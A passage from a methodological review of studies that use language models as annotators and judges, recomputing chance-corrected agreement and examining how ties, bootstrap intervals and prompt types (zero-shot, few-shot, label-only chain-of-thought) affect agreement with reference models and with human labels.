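For most models, the published kappas are close to a rescaled percent agreement, since they subtract roughly the same 7 percent chance agreement for each one. A proper correction lowers the kappas by very different amounts because it subtracts more for models that use one or two labels heavily. Few-shot Llama is two points ahead of Qwen2.5 72B in percent agreement but only about 0.01 ahead in kappa.

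The published percentages also look slightly off. Always answering A should match the crowd on 44.60 percent of logic pairs, but the published figure is 48.28 percent. Random answers should match on 33.3 percent, and the published 35.64 percent is too far above that to be chance with nearly 14,000 pairs.

Both problems may have arisen because the scoring code compared some tag of the winning argument, such as the discussion it came from, instead of the letters A and B. With about a dozen tags, two annotators choosing at random would rarely pick the same one, so the calculated chance agreement would be far too low. In some pairs both arguments would have the same tag, so picking the wrong argument would still count as a match.

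The assumptions reproduce the majority baseline's figures for logic only if about 9 percent of pairs share a tag. With that share, they predict 35.9 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.29 for random answers, very close to the published 35.64 percent and 0.288. The assumptions are still a guess about the team's code, which is public and could be checked. If they are right, few-shot Llama matched the crowd on about 50 percent of pairs, with a kappa of about 0.14, and OLMo 2 7B had a kappa of 0.00, which is consistent with its useless ranking.

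Much of the study still holds. The rank correlations, including Llama's 0.477, don't depend on kappa, and the random baseline's rank correlation is −0.014, close to zero as expected. The alphas between runs look right, judging by the one recalculated above. The percent agreements may all be a few points too high, but they can still be used to compare configurations. The claim that Llama's labels reach "moderate" agreement with the crowd is wrong, because kappa is 0.19 or below, which is "slight" agreement under the 1977 convention.

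### Rare labels

One of the three treatment categories in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* was whether a medical answer suggested a lab test, a specialist or a similar resource. Few answers did. Llama and Olmo agreed on 97.58 percent of the answers, and Llama and Qwen on 96.22 percent, but both pairs had a kappa of 0.000. Olmo and Qwen agreed on 96.24 percent, with a kappa of 0.375.

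A kappa of exactly zero next to such high agreement suggests that Llama never answered yes, which makes it the constant annotator of the baseline check. If Llama always answered no, every disagreement with it was a yes from the other model, so Olmo answered yes on 2.42 percent of answers and Qwen on 3.78 percent. Those two disagreed on 3.76 percent, so both must have answered yes on 1.22 percent. These shares give a kappa of 0.375, which matches the published value.

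Percent agreement can't distinguish a model that never finds the rare label from a pair of models that partly agree on where it belongs. With labels this rare, it helps to look at the yes answers alone. Olmo's and Qwen's yes rates add up to 2.42 + 3.78 = 6.20 percent. Of those 6.20 percentage points, 2.44 were shared, so about 39 percent of their yes answers had a match, compared with zero for Llama.

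Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, ran into the same problem using human labels as the standard. They asked four language models to mark nine features in 263 comments from people who had looked for vulnerabilities in code, such as whether a comment mentions a line number or a possible exploit. Most comments lack any given useful feature, so a model can score well by mostly answering no. Accuracy was over 75 percent, but correcting for chance roughly halved it, so the agreement expected by chance must have been around 60 percent.

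Camporese's team sensibly compared each model's kappa with the kappa between the human annotator it would replace and that person's reviewer, on the principle that a model shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than a person. This also avoids relying on the arbitrary verbal scale, since some labels are hard enough that two careful people reach a kappa of only 0.5.

### Ties

Dropping ties raises almost any agreement score. In the invented table at the start of this section, neither annotator chose Tie on 80 of the 100 pairs, and the two agree on 65 of those. Dropping the other 20 pairs changes no labels, but it raises percent agreement from 70 to 81 and kappa from 0.49 to 0.61.

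In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replace people in deciding which of two chatbots had given the better answer. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result became a standard argument for using models as judges.

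In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) got very different results. For 40 general questions, they had GPT-4 write answers with planted flaws, such as factual errors, bad grammar or missing detail. Two models, 20 experts and 377 crowd workers then judged pairs of answers. Kappa was 0.11 between GPT-4 and the crowd, 0.09 between GPT-4 and the experts, and 0.08 between the crowd and the experts. Only GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 agreed to any real extent, with a kappa of 0.51.

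Wu and Aji attributed the contrast to the 80 percent figure leaving out ties and inconsistent votes. With those included, they pointed out, Zheng's team had found agreement of about 60 percent. They called this "slightly better than random guessing", which understates the agreement. Random guessing among A, B and Tie matches a third of the time, while guessing between A and B matches half the time. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, 80 percent without ties is 0.6 and 60 percent with them is 0.4, which is lower but still well above the 0 expected from guessing. Ties also can't explain the whole contrast, because Wu and Aji were quoting kappas on answers they had deliberately made hard to compare.

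Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and recorded a tie whenever its verdict flipped. On a test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65.0 percent of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8 percent. Excluding ties therefore removes mostly close calls, so agreement is measured on an easier task than the one the model will face in use.

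A team can leave ties out if it only wants to know which of two systems wins when there is a clear winner. But in the counterspeech data, 224 of the 450 same-post pairs for coherence are Ties, so dropping them would discard half the evidence. The safest course is to report the scores with and without ties, along with the number of pairs dropped.

Comparing how often each annotator answers Tie is also useful, because a difference in these rates limits how often they can agree. Few-shot Llama labeled only 1.9 percent of argument pairs a Tie, while the crowd did so for 15.9 percent, so Llama could match the crowd on at most 86 percent of pairs. A prompt that made Llama answer Tie more often might raise its agreement without making it any better at identifying the stronger argument.

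### How far to trust the second decimal

A kappa from a few hundred pairs needs a confidence interval. The textbook formulas assume that the items are independent, but pairs usually aren't. A post with ten replies produces 45 pairs, and each reply appears in nine of them, so a model that misjudges one reply can get nine pairs wrong.

Alali and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole posts, a method called the cluster bootstrap. It goes like this:

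1. Draw posts at random from the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original. Some posts will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Bring along all the replies to each drawn post.
3. Recompute kappa on the result.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the values.

Resampling single pairs would be the wrong choice here, because it treats 45 pairs about one post as 45 separate pieces of evidence.

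Assuming that the pairs are independent can make the interval much too narrow. For aggressiveness, Qwen2.5 72B with a few-shot prompt had a kappa of 0.130 on 5,963 pairs of replies to different posts, with an interval from 0.073 to 0.186. That interval is 0.11 wide, nearly three times the width of roughly 0.04 expected if the pairs had been independent. For coherence, the same model with a zero-shot prompt had a kappa of 0.245 on 450 same-post pairs, and the interval, from 0.198 to 0.301, was slightly narrower. The aggressiveness estimate was no more precise despite using thirteen times as many pairs, because those pairs reused the same replies many times.

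For the argument data, the topic is the natural unit to resample, because arguments from different topics are never paired. With only 20 topics, the interval will be rough, and probably wider than the one percentage point either way that we would get by treating pairs as independent. But it is the relevant interval for anyone who wants to use the model on a new topic.

To compare two scores, researchers should resample the difference between them. Alali's team had Qwen2.5 72B judge coherence on the same-post pairs in two ways. Choosing between the replies directly gave the kappa of 0.245. Rating each reply separately and converting the ratings into A, B or Tie gave 0.353, with an interval from 0.284 to 0.425. The team then computed both kappas on each resample and subtracted one from the other. The difference was 0.107, with an interval from 0.053 to 0.163, which excludes zero even though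 the two kappas' own intervals overlap. This can happen because both scores come from the same posts, so a resample with many difficult posts tends to lower both.

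## How the three prompt types change agreement with the reference model

In the argument study, the prompt affected a candidate's agreement with the reference mainly by changing how often the candidate answered Tie. The reference, few-shot Llama 3.3 70B, hardly ever answered Tie, so nearly every Tie from a candidate counted as a disagreement. With demonstrations, most candidates answered Tie less often and their scores rose, in many cases even though they were no better at picking the same winner as Llama.

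In the counterspeech study, demonstrations mostly lowered agreement between models. Neither study tested ordinary chain-of-thought, because the models could not write any reasoning.

### How a prompt can change a label

Suppose a candidate reads the two bus-fare arguments and gives Tie a probability of 0.40, A 0.35 and B 0.25. At temperature 0 the label is Tie, but a small shift in probability towards A would make it A, even if the cause had nothing to do with the arguments.

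The demonstrations in a prompt can shift a model's verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct ones. They gave it four demonstrations and varied how many had the verdict Yes, while keeping the 200 answers it judged the same. On one dataset, the model accepted 55 to 58 percent of the answers when one or two demonstrations had the verdict Yes, close to the 56.5 percent in the human consensus, and 86 percent when three did. An excess of No verdicts had no comparable effect, perhaps because the model already leaned towards Yes. Only one set of demonstrations had three Yes verdicts, and it also covered a different mix of question types, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain.

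The argument study's demonstrations included one example of each answer, but Mistral 7B's labels were still unbalanced. With demonstrations, it answered B on 95 percent of the logic pairs, A on 85 percent of the rhetoric pairs and Tie on 63 percent of the dialectic pairs. Without them, Tie was its most common answer for all three qualities. The three few-shot prompts differed only in their example arguments and the word naming the quality, so the examples probably caused the differences between qualities.

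Ocampo and colleagues tried only one set of examples per topic and quality. When Ahmad and colleagues drew five different single examples, the share of accepted answers ranged from 53 to 71 percent. Some of that spread occurred because the model that wrote the answers also saw the examples. Even so, a few-shot score from one set of examples should be read with a wide margin of error.

Inconsistent capitalisation in the template may also have discouraged Ties. The instructions and the list of permitted answers use "Tie", but the third demonstration, as printed in the paper's appendix, ends with "tie". If the software permits only "Tie", it discards any probability the model assigns to "tie". This can't be the whole explanation, since four of the eleven candidates answered Tie more often with demonstrations than without.

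The criteria in a chain-of-thought prompt change the question. With the zero-shot prompt, the model has to judge only which argument is "dialectically stronger", which could be read in several ways. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it has to judge which argument the audience would accept, which contributes more to a constructive dialogue, and which deals better with counterarguments. Llama 3.3 70B picked A on 66 percent of the dialectic pairs with the zero-shot prompt and on 48 percent with the criteria, but on the rhetoric pairs the share rose from 55 to 62 percent.

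Criteria can also favor different arguments. In the bus-fare pair, commuters might accept Argument A more readily, Argument B might add more to the discussion by bringing in people without cars, and neither addresses a counterargument. The prompt has no rule for weighing the three criteria, so Tie is a reasonable answer. Seven of the eleven candidates answered Tie more often with the criteria than without them.

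Written reasoning would also influence the model's answer, because the model computes each word from the preceding text, including its own sentences. A model that has just written "neither argument considers the cost" is more likely to finish with Tie.

### Arguments: mostly a matter of Ties

The table compares each model with few-shot Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell gives the zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought results, in that order, averaged over the three qualities. The rank correlation is between the two models' Bradley-Terry rankings.

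| Model | Agreement, % | Share of Ties, % | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26 / 39 / 16 | 69 / 22 / 83 | 0.53 / 0.07 / 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 / 60 / 43 | 17 / 1 / 30 | 0.50 / 0.24 / 0.20 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 37 / 46 / 42 | 21 / 1 / 15 | −0.04 / −0.07 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67 / 72 / 57 | 11 / 3 / 15 | 0.64 / 0.63 / 0.49 |
| Command R 7B | 54 / 49 / 46 | 10 / 18 / 27 | 0.45 / 0.38 / 0.44 |
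| Mixtral 8×7B | 43 / 53 / 33 | 28 / 14 / 41 | 0.34 / 0.33 / 0.16 |
| Mistral 22B | 43 / 48 / 42 | 7 / 9 / 10 | −0.05 / 0.06 / −0.06 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 53 / 56 / 58 | 25 / 14 / 16 | 0.66 / 0.59 / 0.67 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 46 / 58 / 53 | 35 / 12 / 20 | 0.55 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ~76 / ~73 / ~71 | 9 / 14 / 13 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Command R+ 104B | ~64 / ~62 / 65 | 12 / 16 / 10 | 0.59 / 0.63 / 0.58 |
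| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 / reference / ~81 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0.89 / reference / 0.86 |

Figures marked ~ are percent agreement converted from the published kappas. Those kappas are wrong as chance-corrected scores, as the previous section explained, but they follow percent agreement closely enough that the conversion is accurate to within about half a percentage point.

No prompt type gives the highest agreement in every case. Even the published kappas, read simply as another form of percent agreement, are highest with a different prompt for each of three models. Few-shot is highest for Qwen2.5 7B (0.640 zero-shot, 0.693 few-shot, 0.542 chain-of-thought), zero-shot for Qwen2.5 72B (0.741, 0.708, 0.691 in the same order), and chain-of-thought for OLMo 2 32B (0.500, 0.529, 0.553).

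The best prompt type depended on the measure of agreement. Few-shot prompting gave the highest percent agreement for seven of the eleven candidates, but zero-shot prompting gave the highest rank correlation for seven of the eleven.

Changes in the share of Ties explain most of the changes in agreement. Each candidate has two prompt changes, from zero-shot to few-shot and from zero-shot to chain-of-thought, for 22 in all. In 21 of them, agreement moved in the opposite direction from the candidate's share of Ties. The exception is Mistral 22B with the few-shot prompt, where agreement rose by almost five points despite slightly more Ties.

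Ties do far less damage to a ranking. Ocampo and colleagues counted each Tie as one win for each argument in the Bradley-Terry fit, so a model that often answers Tie can still produce a good ranking from its remaining answers.

The change was most striking for Mistral 7B. With the zero-shot prompt, it named a winner on only 31 percent of pairs, but it picked the same winner as Llama on about four in five of those. With demonstrations, it named a winner on 78 percent of pairs but matched Llama's choice only about half the time, no better than chance. Its percent agreement still rose from 26 to 39 because Llama almost never answers Tie, so guessing a winner at random agrees with Llama more often than answering Tie does. Its ranking bore a fair resemblance to Llama's with the zero-shot prompt and almost none with demonstrations.

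Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Demonstrations raised its published kappa from 0.498 to 0.566, but the Pearson correlation between its Bradley-Terry scores and the reference's fell from 0.497 to 0.228. (Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, while rank correlation compares only their order.) With demonstrations, the model answered A on 74 percent of pairs, up from 47 percent. The reference also favours A, so more matches would be expected by chance. Kappa recalculated from the label counts falls from about 0.20 to 0.15, as the correlation does.

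The same recalculation removes most of the apparent benefit of demonstrations. Demonstrations raised percent agreement for eight of the eleven candidates, but the recalculated kappa rose by more than 0.01 for only two, OLMo 2 7B and Mixtral 8×22B, and fell by more than 0.01 for five. Few-shot candidates saw the same examples as the few-shot reference, but any advantage this gave them was too small to show up here for most models.

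OLMo 2 32B showed the clearest real gain, with the chain-of-thought prompt. Its percent agreement rose from 53 to 58, its recalculated kappa from about 0.24 to 0.28, and its rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.67.

If a team doesn't report the share of Ties under each prompt, readers can't tell whether a prompt makes a model judge more like the reference or only makes it choose Tie less often.

### The reference model against itself

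Llama 3.3 70B's few-shot labels match its zero-shot labels on 84.45 percent of pairs and its chain-of-thought labels on about 81 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from the prompt, since Llama's labels barely changed between runs of the same prompt.

A candidate that reaches 84 percent agreement is as close to the reference labels as the reference model itself would be under another reasonable prompt. Ranking candidates above that level makes little sense, because changing the reference model's prompt could easily reverse their order. Zero-shot Qwen2.5 72B reaches about 76 percent, only eight points below that level. Few-shot Qwen2.5 7B reaches 72 percent with a tenth of the parameters.

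Even rewording a prompt can change many labels. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of one instruction, all asking for the same thing. Liu had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini follow each version, at temperature 0, to sort 500 questions by the type of answer expected, such as a number, a place or a person. On average, two versions produced the same label for about 71 percent of questions. Accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 percent across the versions.

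Llama's 84 percent looks much steadier than that, partly because Llama in effect used only two labels, while the question task had six categories. Llama's label frequencies alone would give about 51 percent agreement. Llama is also a much larger model than the ones Liu tested.

Voting across several wordings makes the labels much more consistent. When Liu took the majority label from five wordings, agreement between one group of wordings and another rose to nearly 90 percent, and with ten wordings it reached 95 percent. This is expensive for a large labelling job but affordable for a reference model, whose labels a team collects once and reuses for every candidate. Ten wordings of the argument task would take about 419,000 labels for all three qualities, less than a tenth of what Ocampo and colleagues collected in total. As with repeated runs, though, voting can't remove an error that all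 the wordings share.

A team can express this stability as one number by treating each prompt as a separate annotator and computing Krippendorff's alpha. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) also computes alpha this way for repeated runs of a single prompt, with each run as an annotator.

### Replies to hate speech

Alali and colleagues always gave the reference model the same type of prompt as the candidate model. The table gives the average kappa between OLMo 2 32B and the other eleven models, with linear weights for the ratings. Small models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and large ones have 70 billion or more. The medium models are Mistral 22B and the two Mixtral models, which use only part of their parameters for each word. The last column leaves out aggressiveness, while the other two average all four qualities.

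| Candidates | Prompt | Ratings | Pairs, same post | Pairs, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Zero-shot | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Small | Few-shot | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Small | Chain-of-thought | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Medium | Zero-shot | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Medium | Few-shot | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Medium | Chain-of-thought | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Large | Zero-shot | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
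| Large | Few-shot | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Large | Chain-of-thought | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

On pairs from the same post, zero-shot prompting gave the highest agreement in every size group and few-shot prompting gave the lowest. Size mattered more than the prompt, since large models with their worst prompt agreed with OLMo more closely than medium models with their best.

The fall in agreement under few-shot prompting is surprising, because the candidate and the reference saw demonstrations from the same source, chosen for the same target group, which might be expected to make their answers more similar. But models can react differently to the same demonstrations. In the argument study, OLMo 2 7B favoured B in response to them, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured A. When shared demonstrations shift two models towards different labels, the models agree less.

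Something similar may have happened to OLMo 2 7B in the counterspeech study. On pairs from the same post, its kappa with the larger OLMo 2 model fell from 0.374 to 0.016 for relevance and from 0.461 to 0.009 for coherence. Values so close to zero suggest that it gave nearly every pair the same label. OLMo 2 7B accounts for the small models' whole decline on relevance, since their average without it is 0.37 under both prompts.

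Stronger models lost agreement too. For coherence on the same pairs, Llama 3.3 70B's kappa with OLMo 2 32B was 0.764 (interval 0.710 to 0.827) under zero-shot prompting, 0.624 with demonstrations, and 0.670 with chain-of-thought. Mixtral 8×7B's kappa fell from 0.687 to 0.234 with demonstrations, but only to 0.633 with chain-of-thought.

Command R+, by contrast, benefited from demonstrations on pairs from different posts, where its kappa rose from 0.126 to 0.332 for relevance and from 0.120 to 0.385 for suitableness. These gains are the main reason few-shot prompting looks as good as zero-shot for large models in the last column.

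Demonstrations look unhelpful for most models in both studies once the argument study's kappas are properly corrected for chance, as the counterspeech study's already were. The studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. In the argument study, demonstrations moved most candidates towards a fixed set of reference labels that contained hardly any Ties, whereas in the counterspeech study the reference's labels could change too.

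### Chain-of-thought without the reasoning

Both studies used label-only chain-of-thought, so their results show the effect of adding criteria to a prompt. Alali and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show how well the models would do if they could reason freely.

The models often failed at the rating task by giving every reply the same rating. Of the 48 combinations of model and rated quality, this happened in 17 with zero-shot prompting, 15 with few-shot and 33 with chain-of-thought. Four models did this under almost every prompt. For the other eight models, it happened in one of 32 combinations with zero-shot prompting, none with few-shot and 17 with chain-of-thought.

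Constant ratings always give a kappa of zero, which is why the large models score 0.00 in the table. Qwen2.5 72B gave constant ratings for all four qualities under chain-of-thought. But when it compared pairs of replies from the same post, using the same type of prompt, its kappa with OLMo was 0.741 for coherence and 0.746 for suitableness. It could tell the replies apart, so the problem came from combining the criteria with a rating scale.

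One possible cause is that the software forced a rating before the model would have given one. A model that has just read a list of questions may put most of its probability on starting to answer them, perhaps with "1." for the first question. If the software permits only the digits from 1 to 5, that opening becomes a rating of 1. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by looking at which first words are most probable without the restriction. This explanation wouldn't account for the four models that gave constant ratings under the other prompts as well.

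There is good evidence that forced answers can distort results. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models test questions under 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 when the software took the most probable answer option, but 0.005 when another model read the full answer and decided whether it was correct. People who checked a sample of answers found that correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73 percent of questions. Those questions have known answers, unlike most questions about which of two arguments is better, so judgments of arguments may really be less stable. But restricting the output could account for some of the differences between prompts in both annotation studies.

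Letting a judge write out its reasoning changes its verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges first with an explanation before the verdict, then with an instruction to give only the verdict. Many judges were less consistent without the explanation, on both easy and hard comparisons. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares small Qwen 3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and used less than twice the computation, whereas demonstrations brought modest gains and used more than eight times the computation.

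Chain-of-thought may help less when the prompt already contains good criteria. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges, found diminishing returns from chain-of-thought once the prompt included detailed criteria. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions and chain-of-thought made judges steadier across prompts but barely improved their ability to tell better items from worse ones. A steadier candidate model could therefore get a more repeatable agreement score without agreeing more with the reference model.

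Written reasoning can also hide how close a decision was. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), it sharpens the distribution of a judge's verdicts, which can do harm. A model that starts with probabilities of 0.40 for Tie, 0.35 for A and 0.25 for B may end up almost certain of whichever label its reasoning happens to favour. Against a reference that hardly ever answers Tie, a shift from Tie to A or B would tend to raise percent agreement, for the same reason that demonstrations raised it.

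To find out what written reasoning adds, a team could run each candidate under four prompts: with and without the criteria, and with and without written reasoning. Comparing the results against the same reference labels would separate the effect of the criteria from that of the reasoning. The software should restrict only the final label, after the model has finished its reasoning.

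## Whether the prompt that matches the reference also matches people

A prompt that brings a candidate closer to the reference model doesn't always bring it closer to people. In the counterspeech study, the prompt that gave the highest agreement with the reference on coherence also gave the highest agreement with the experts for nine of the eleven candidates. For relevance, this was true of only four, about as many as picking prompts at random would give. In the argument study, the two kinds of agreement mostly rose and fell together.

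### Replies to hate speech

The gap is clearest in the large models' judgments of relevance. On pairs of replies to the same post, their mean kappa with OLMo 2 32B was 0.665 with the zero-shot prompt, 0.587 with demonstrations and 0.559 with chain-of-thought. Their mean kappa with the experts was 0.102, 0.103 and 0.102 for the same three prompts. A team that looked only at agreement with OLMo 2 32B would choose the zero-shot prompt, even though the choice of prompt barely changed agreement with the experts.

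OLMo's prompt changed along with the candidates', so the fall in agreement isn't due to the candidates alone. OLMo's kappa with the experts on relevance was 0.088, 0.093 and 0.100 under the three prompts. The large models agreed with OLMo least under the prompt that brought OLMo closest to the experts, although these differences in kappa are small enough that they could be noise.

The table gives mean kappas on same-post pairs for zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, in that order. Its medium group excludes OLMo 2 32B.

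| Candidates | Quality | Kappa with OLMo 2 32B | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Relevance | 0.370 / 0.298 / 0.287 | 0.067 / 0.026 / 0.082 |
| Medium | Relevance | 0.508 / 0.365 / 0.375 | 0.072 / 0.073 / 0.064 |
| Large | Relevance | 0.665 / 0.587 / 0.559 | 0.102 / 0.103 / 0.102 |
| Small | Coherence | 0.440 / 0.294 / 0.448 | 0.156 / 0.097 / 0.174 |
| Medium | Coherence | 0.477 / 0.273 / 0.417 | 0.150 / 0.097 / 0.132 |
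| Large | Coherence | 0.717 / 0.623 / 0.674 | 0.210 / 0.193 / 0.200 |

A new prompt can change a candidate's agreement with a fixed reference much more than its agreement with people. Suppose the prompt makes the candidate switch to the reference's label on ten of every hundred pairs. Agreement with the reference rises by ten points. If people agree with the reference on five of those ten pairs, with the candidate's old label on four, and with neither on one, agreement with people rises by only one point.

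Switching from the zero-shot prompt to one of the others usually moved a candidate's agreement with OLMo and its agreement with the experts in the same direction. Eleven candidates, three qualities and two prompt changes give 66 cases, leaving out suitableness, where the models barely agreed with the experts. Both kinds of agreement moved the same way in 51 cases and in opposite ways in 12. In the other three, only one of the two changed.

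That is less useful for picking a prompt than it sounds, because the exceptions can include the best prompt. Demonstrations raised Mixtral 8×22B's kappa with the experts on relevance from 0.100 to 0.174, the highest of any configuration for that quality, but lowered its kappa with OLMo from 0.654 to 0.501. A team choosing by agreement with OLMo would have rejected them. Choosing every candidate's relevance prompt this way would have given a mean kappa with the experts of 0.083, the same as using chain-of-thought for all of them.

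Alali and colleagues also measured each prompt's agreement with the experts directly. Over all twelve models and four qualities, the mean kappa on same-post pairs was 0.073 with zero-shot prompts, 0.054 with few-shot and 0.079 with chain-of-thought. They ranked the three prompts within each of the 48 combinations of model and quality, and the prompts differed significantly (p < 0.001). Few-shot did worse than zero-shot in 32 of the 48 (p = 0.012), while chain-of-thought and zero-shot were about even (p = 0.582). These tests treat the 48 combinations as independent, but all of them rest on the same experts' ratings of the same replies, so the p-values are probably too small.

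Small models account for much of the difference. Averaged over the four qualities, their kappas were 0.059, 0.035 and 0.077 in the same order, while the large models' were 0.088, 0.084 and 0.084. The means for all models were 0.024, 0.019 and 0.025 on pairs from different posts, and 0.022, 0.018 and 0.013 on ratings. The differences were not significant on either the pairs from different posts or the ratings.

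The effect of demonstrations can also depend on the answer format. When Mixtral 8×7B compared replies directly for coherence, demonstrations cut its kappa with the experts from 0.207 to 0.074. When it rated each reply separately and the team converted the ratings into A, B or Tie, demonstrations raised its kappa on the same pairs from 0.305 to 0.343. The demonstrations also differed, with five rated replies in the rating prompt and three compared pairs in the comparison prompt.

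The criteria in the chain-of-thought prompt had similarly mixed effects on ratings. For coherence, they raised OLMo 2 32B's weighted kappa from 0.136 to 0.188, the second-highest score in the rating task. Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 0.171 to zero because it gave every reply the same rating. Alali's team notes that Hengle and colleagues, who collected the expert ratings, had already found that chain-of-thought prompting brought GPT-4 closer to the experts on all four qualities but helped open-weight models less consistently.

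### Arguments

The next table compares each model in the argument study with the crowd workers. Each cell again gives the zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought results, averaged over the three qualities. The scoring problem described earlier may have raised all the percentages slightly.

| Model | Agreement with the crowd, % | Rank correlation with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 / 39.5 / 22.4 | 0.23 / 0.08 / 0.21 |
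| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7 / 46.6 / 37.0 | 0.26 / 0.16 / 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 39.1 / 44.5 / 41.1 | −0.03 / −0.10 / 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.5 / 49.6 / 44.9 | 0.33 / 0.36 / 0.20 |
| Command R 7B | 46.3 / 43.0 / 40.3 | 0.36 / 0.30 / 0.34 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 40.1 / 44.2 / 35.7 | 0.17 / 0.25 / 0.08 |
| Mistral 22B | 42.9 / 42.7 / 42.1 | −0.09 / −0.05 / −0.08 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 42.4 / 44.3 / 45.3 | 0.38 / 0.30 / 0.38 |
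| Mixtral 8×22B | 38.0 / 46.0 / 42.7 | 0.23 / 0.27 / 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.3 / 52.9 / 52.4 | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50.8 / 49.0 / 49.6 | 0.47 / 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Command R+ 104B | 47.1 / 45.6 / 47.4 | 0.36 / 0.38 / 0.36 |

With few-shot Llama 3.3 70B as the reference, there are again 22 changes from the zero-shot prompt across the eleven candidates. In 21 of them, percent agreement with Llama and with the crowd moved in the same direction. The exception was Mistral 22B with demonstrations, which gained almost five points in agreement with Llama and lost a quarter of a point with the crowd. Choosing each candidate's prompt by its agreement with Llama would have picked the prompt that agreed most with the crowd for ten of the eleven.

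Ties explain part of this. The crowd and Llama both chose Tie less often than many candidates did, so a candidate could agree more with both just by choosing Tie less often. In the rankings, which Ties affect less, agreement with the crowd and agreement with Llama still rose or fell together in 18 of 22 cases. In three of the four exceptions, Qwen2.5 7B and both Mixtral models, demonstrations brought the model's ranking closer to the crowd's and further from Llama's.

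How well each reference agrees with people may explain why Llama was the better guide. Llama's kappa with the crowd, recalculated from the label counts, was at most about 0.19. OLMo's kappa with the experts on same-post pairs was about 0.2 for coherence, between 0.12 and 0.16 for aggressiveness, about 0.09 for relevance and about zero for suitableness. The prompt that agreed most with OLMo also agreed most with the experts for nine candidates on coherence, eight on aggressiveness, four on relevance and four on suitableness. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the arithmetic above, because adopting the reference's labels helps only where people agree with the reference. A team would need human labels to find out whether its own reference agrees with people closely enough.

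Which prompt best matches human labels can depend on the measure of agreement. Demonstrations raised Mistral 7B's percent agreement with the crowd from 27 to 39 percent but lowered its rank correlation from 0.23 to 0.08. For five of the twelve models, percent agreement and rank correlation are highest with different prompts. Demonstrations lowered rank correlation with people for every small model except Qwen2.5 7B, but raised percent agreement for four of the five. Ocampo and colleagues write that both correlation and agreement fell for the small models other than Qwen2.5 7B, which is true only of rank correlation.

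### Other studies with human labels

JUDGE-BENCH (Bavaresco et al., 2025) compared models' judgments with people's across 20 evaluation tasks and found that agreement varied widely by model, dataset and the property being judged. More recent comparisons of prompts have found similar variation.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, mainly propose a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, but they also compare prompts. They gave four proprietary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini 1.5) five tasks:

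- naming the relationship between two associated words
- judging emotional support for queer teenagers
- comparing chatbot conversations
- rating summaries
- rating the quality of prompts

The few-shot prompt contained four randomly chosen examples, each with the human majority's label. The chain-of-thought prompt, unlike those in the two 2026 studies, asked for a written explanation before the label.

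Calderon and colleagues conclude that demonstrations improved nearly all the models. The models' scores against people, measured as accuracy or correlation depending on the task, are more mixed. Demonstrations raised the score in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in 6. The average rose on four of the five tasks, but not on chatbot conversations. The biggest gain was on summaries, where the mean correlation with people rose from about 0.48 to 0.59. The team attributes this to the examples bringing the models' use of the rating scale closer to people's, which makes sense for a task where the model otherwise has no example of what deserves a 3.

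Written reasoning had less effect, raising the score in 7 of the 20 combinations, lowering it in 9 and leaving it unchanged in 4. Demonstrations could affect models in opposite ways on the same task. On emotional support, they raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.66 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.65 to 0.55.

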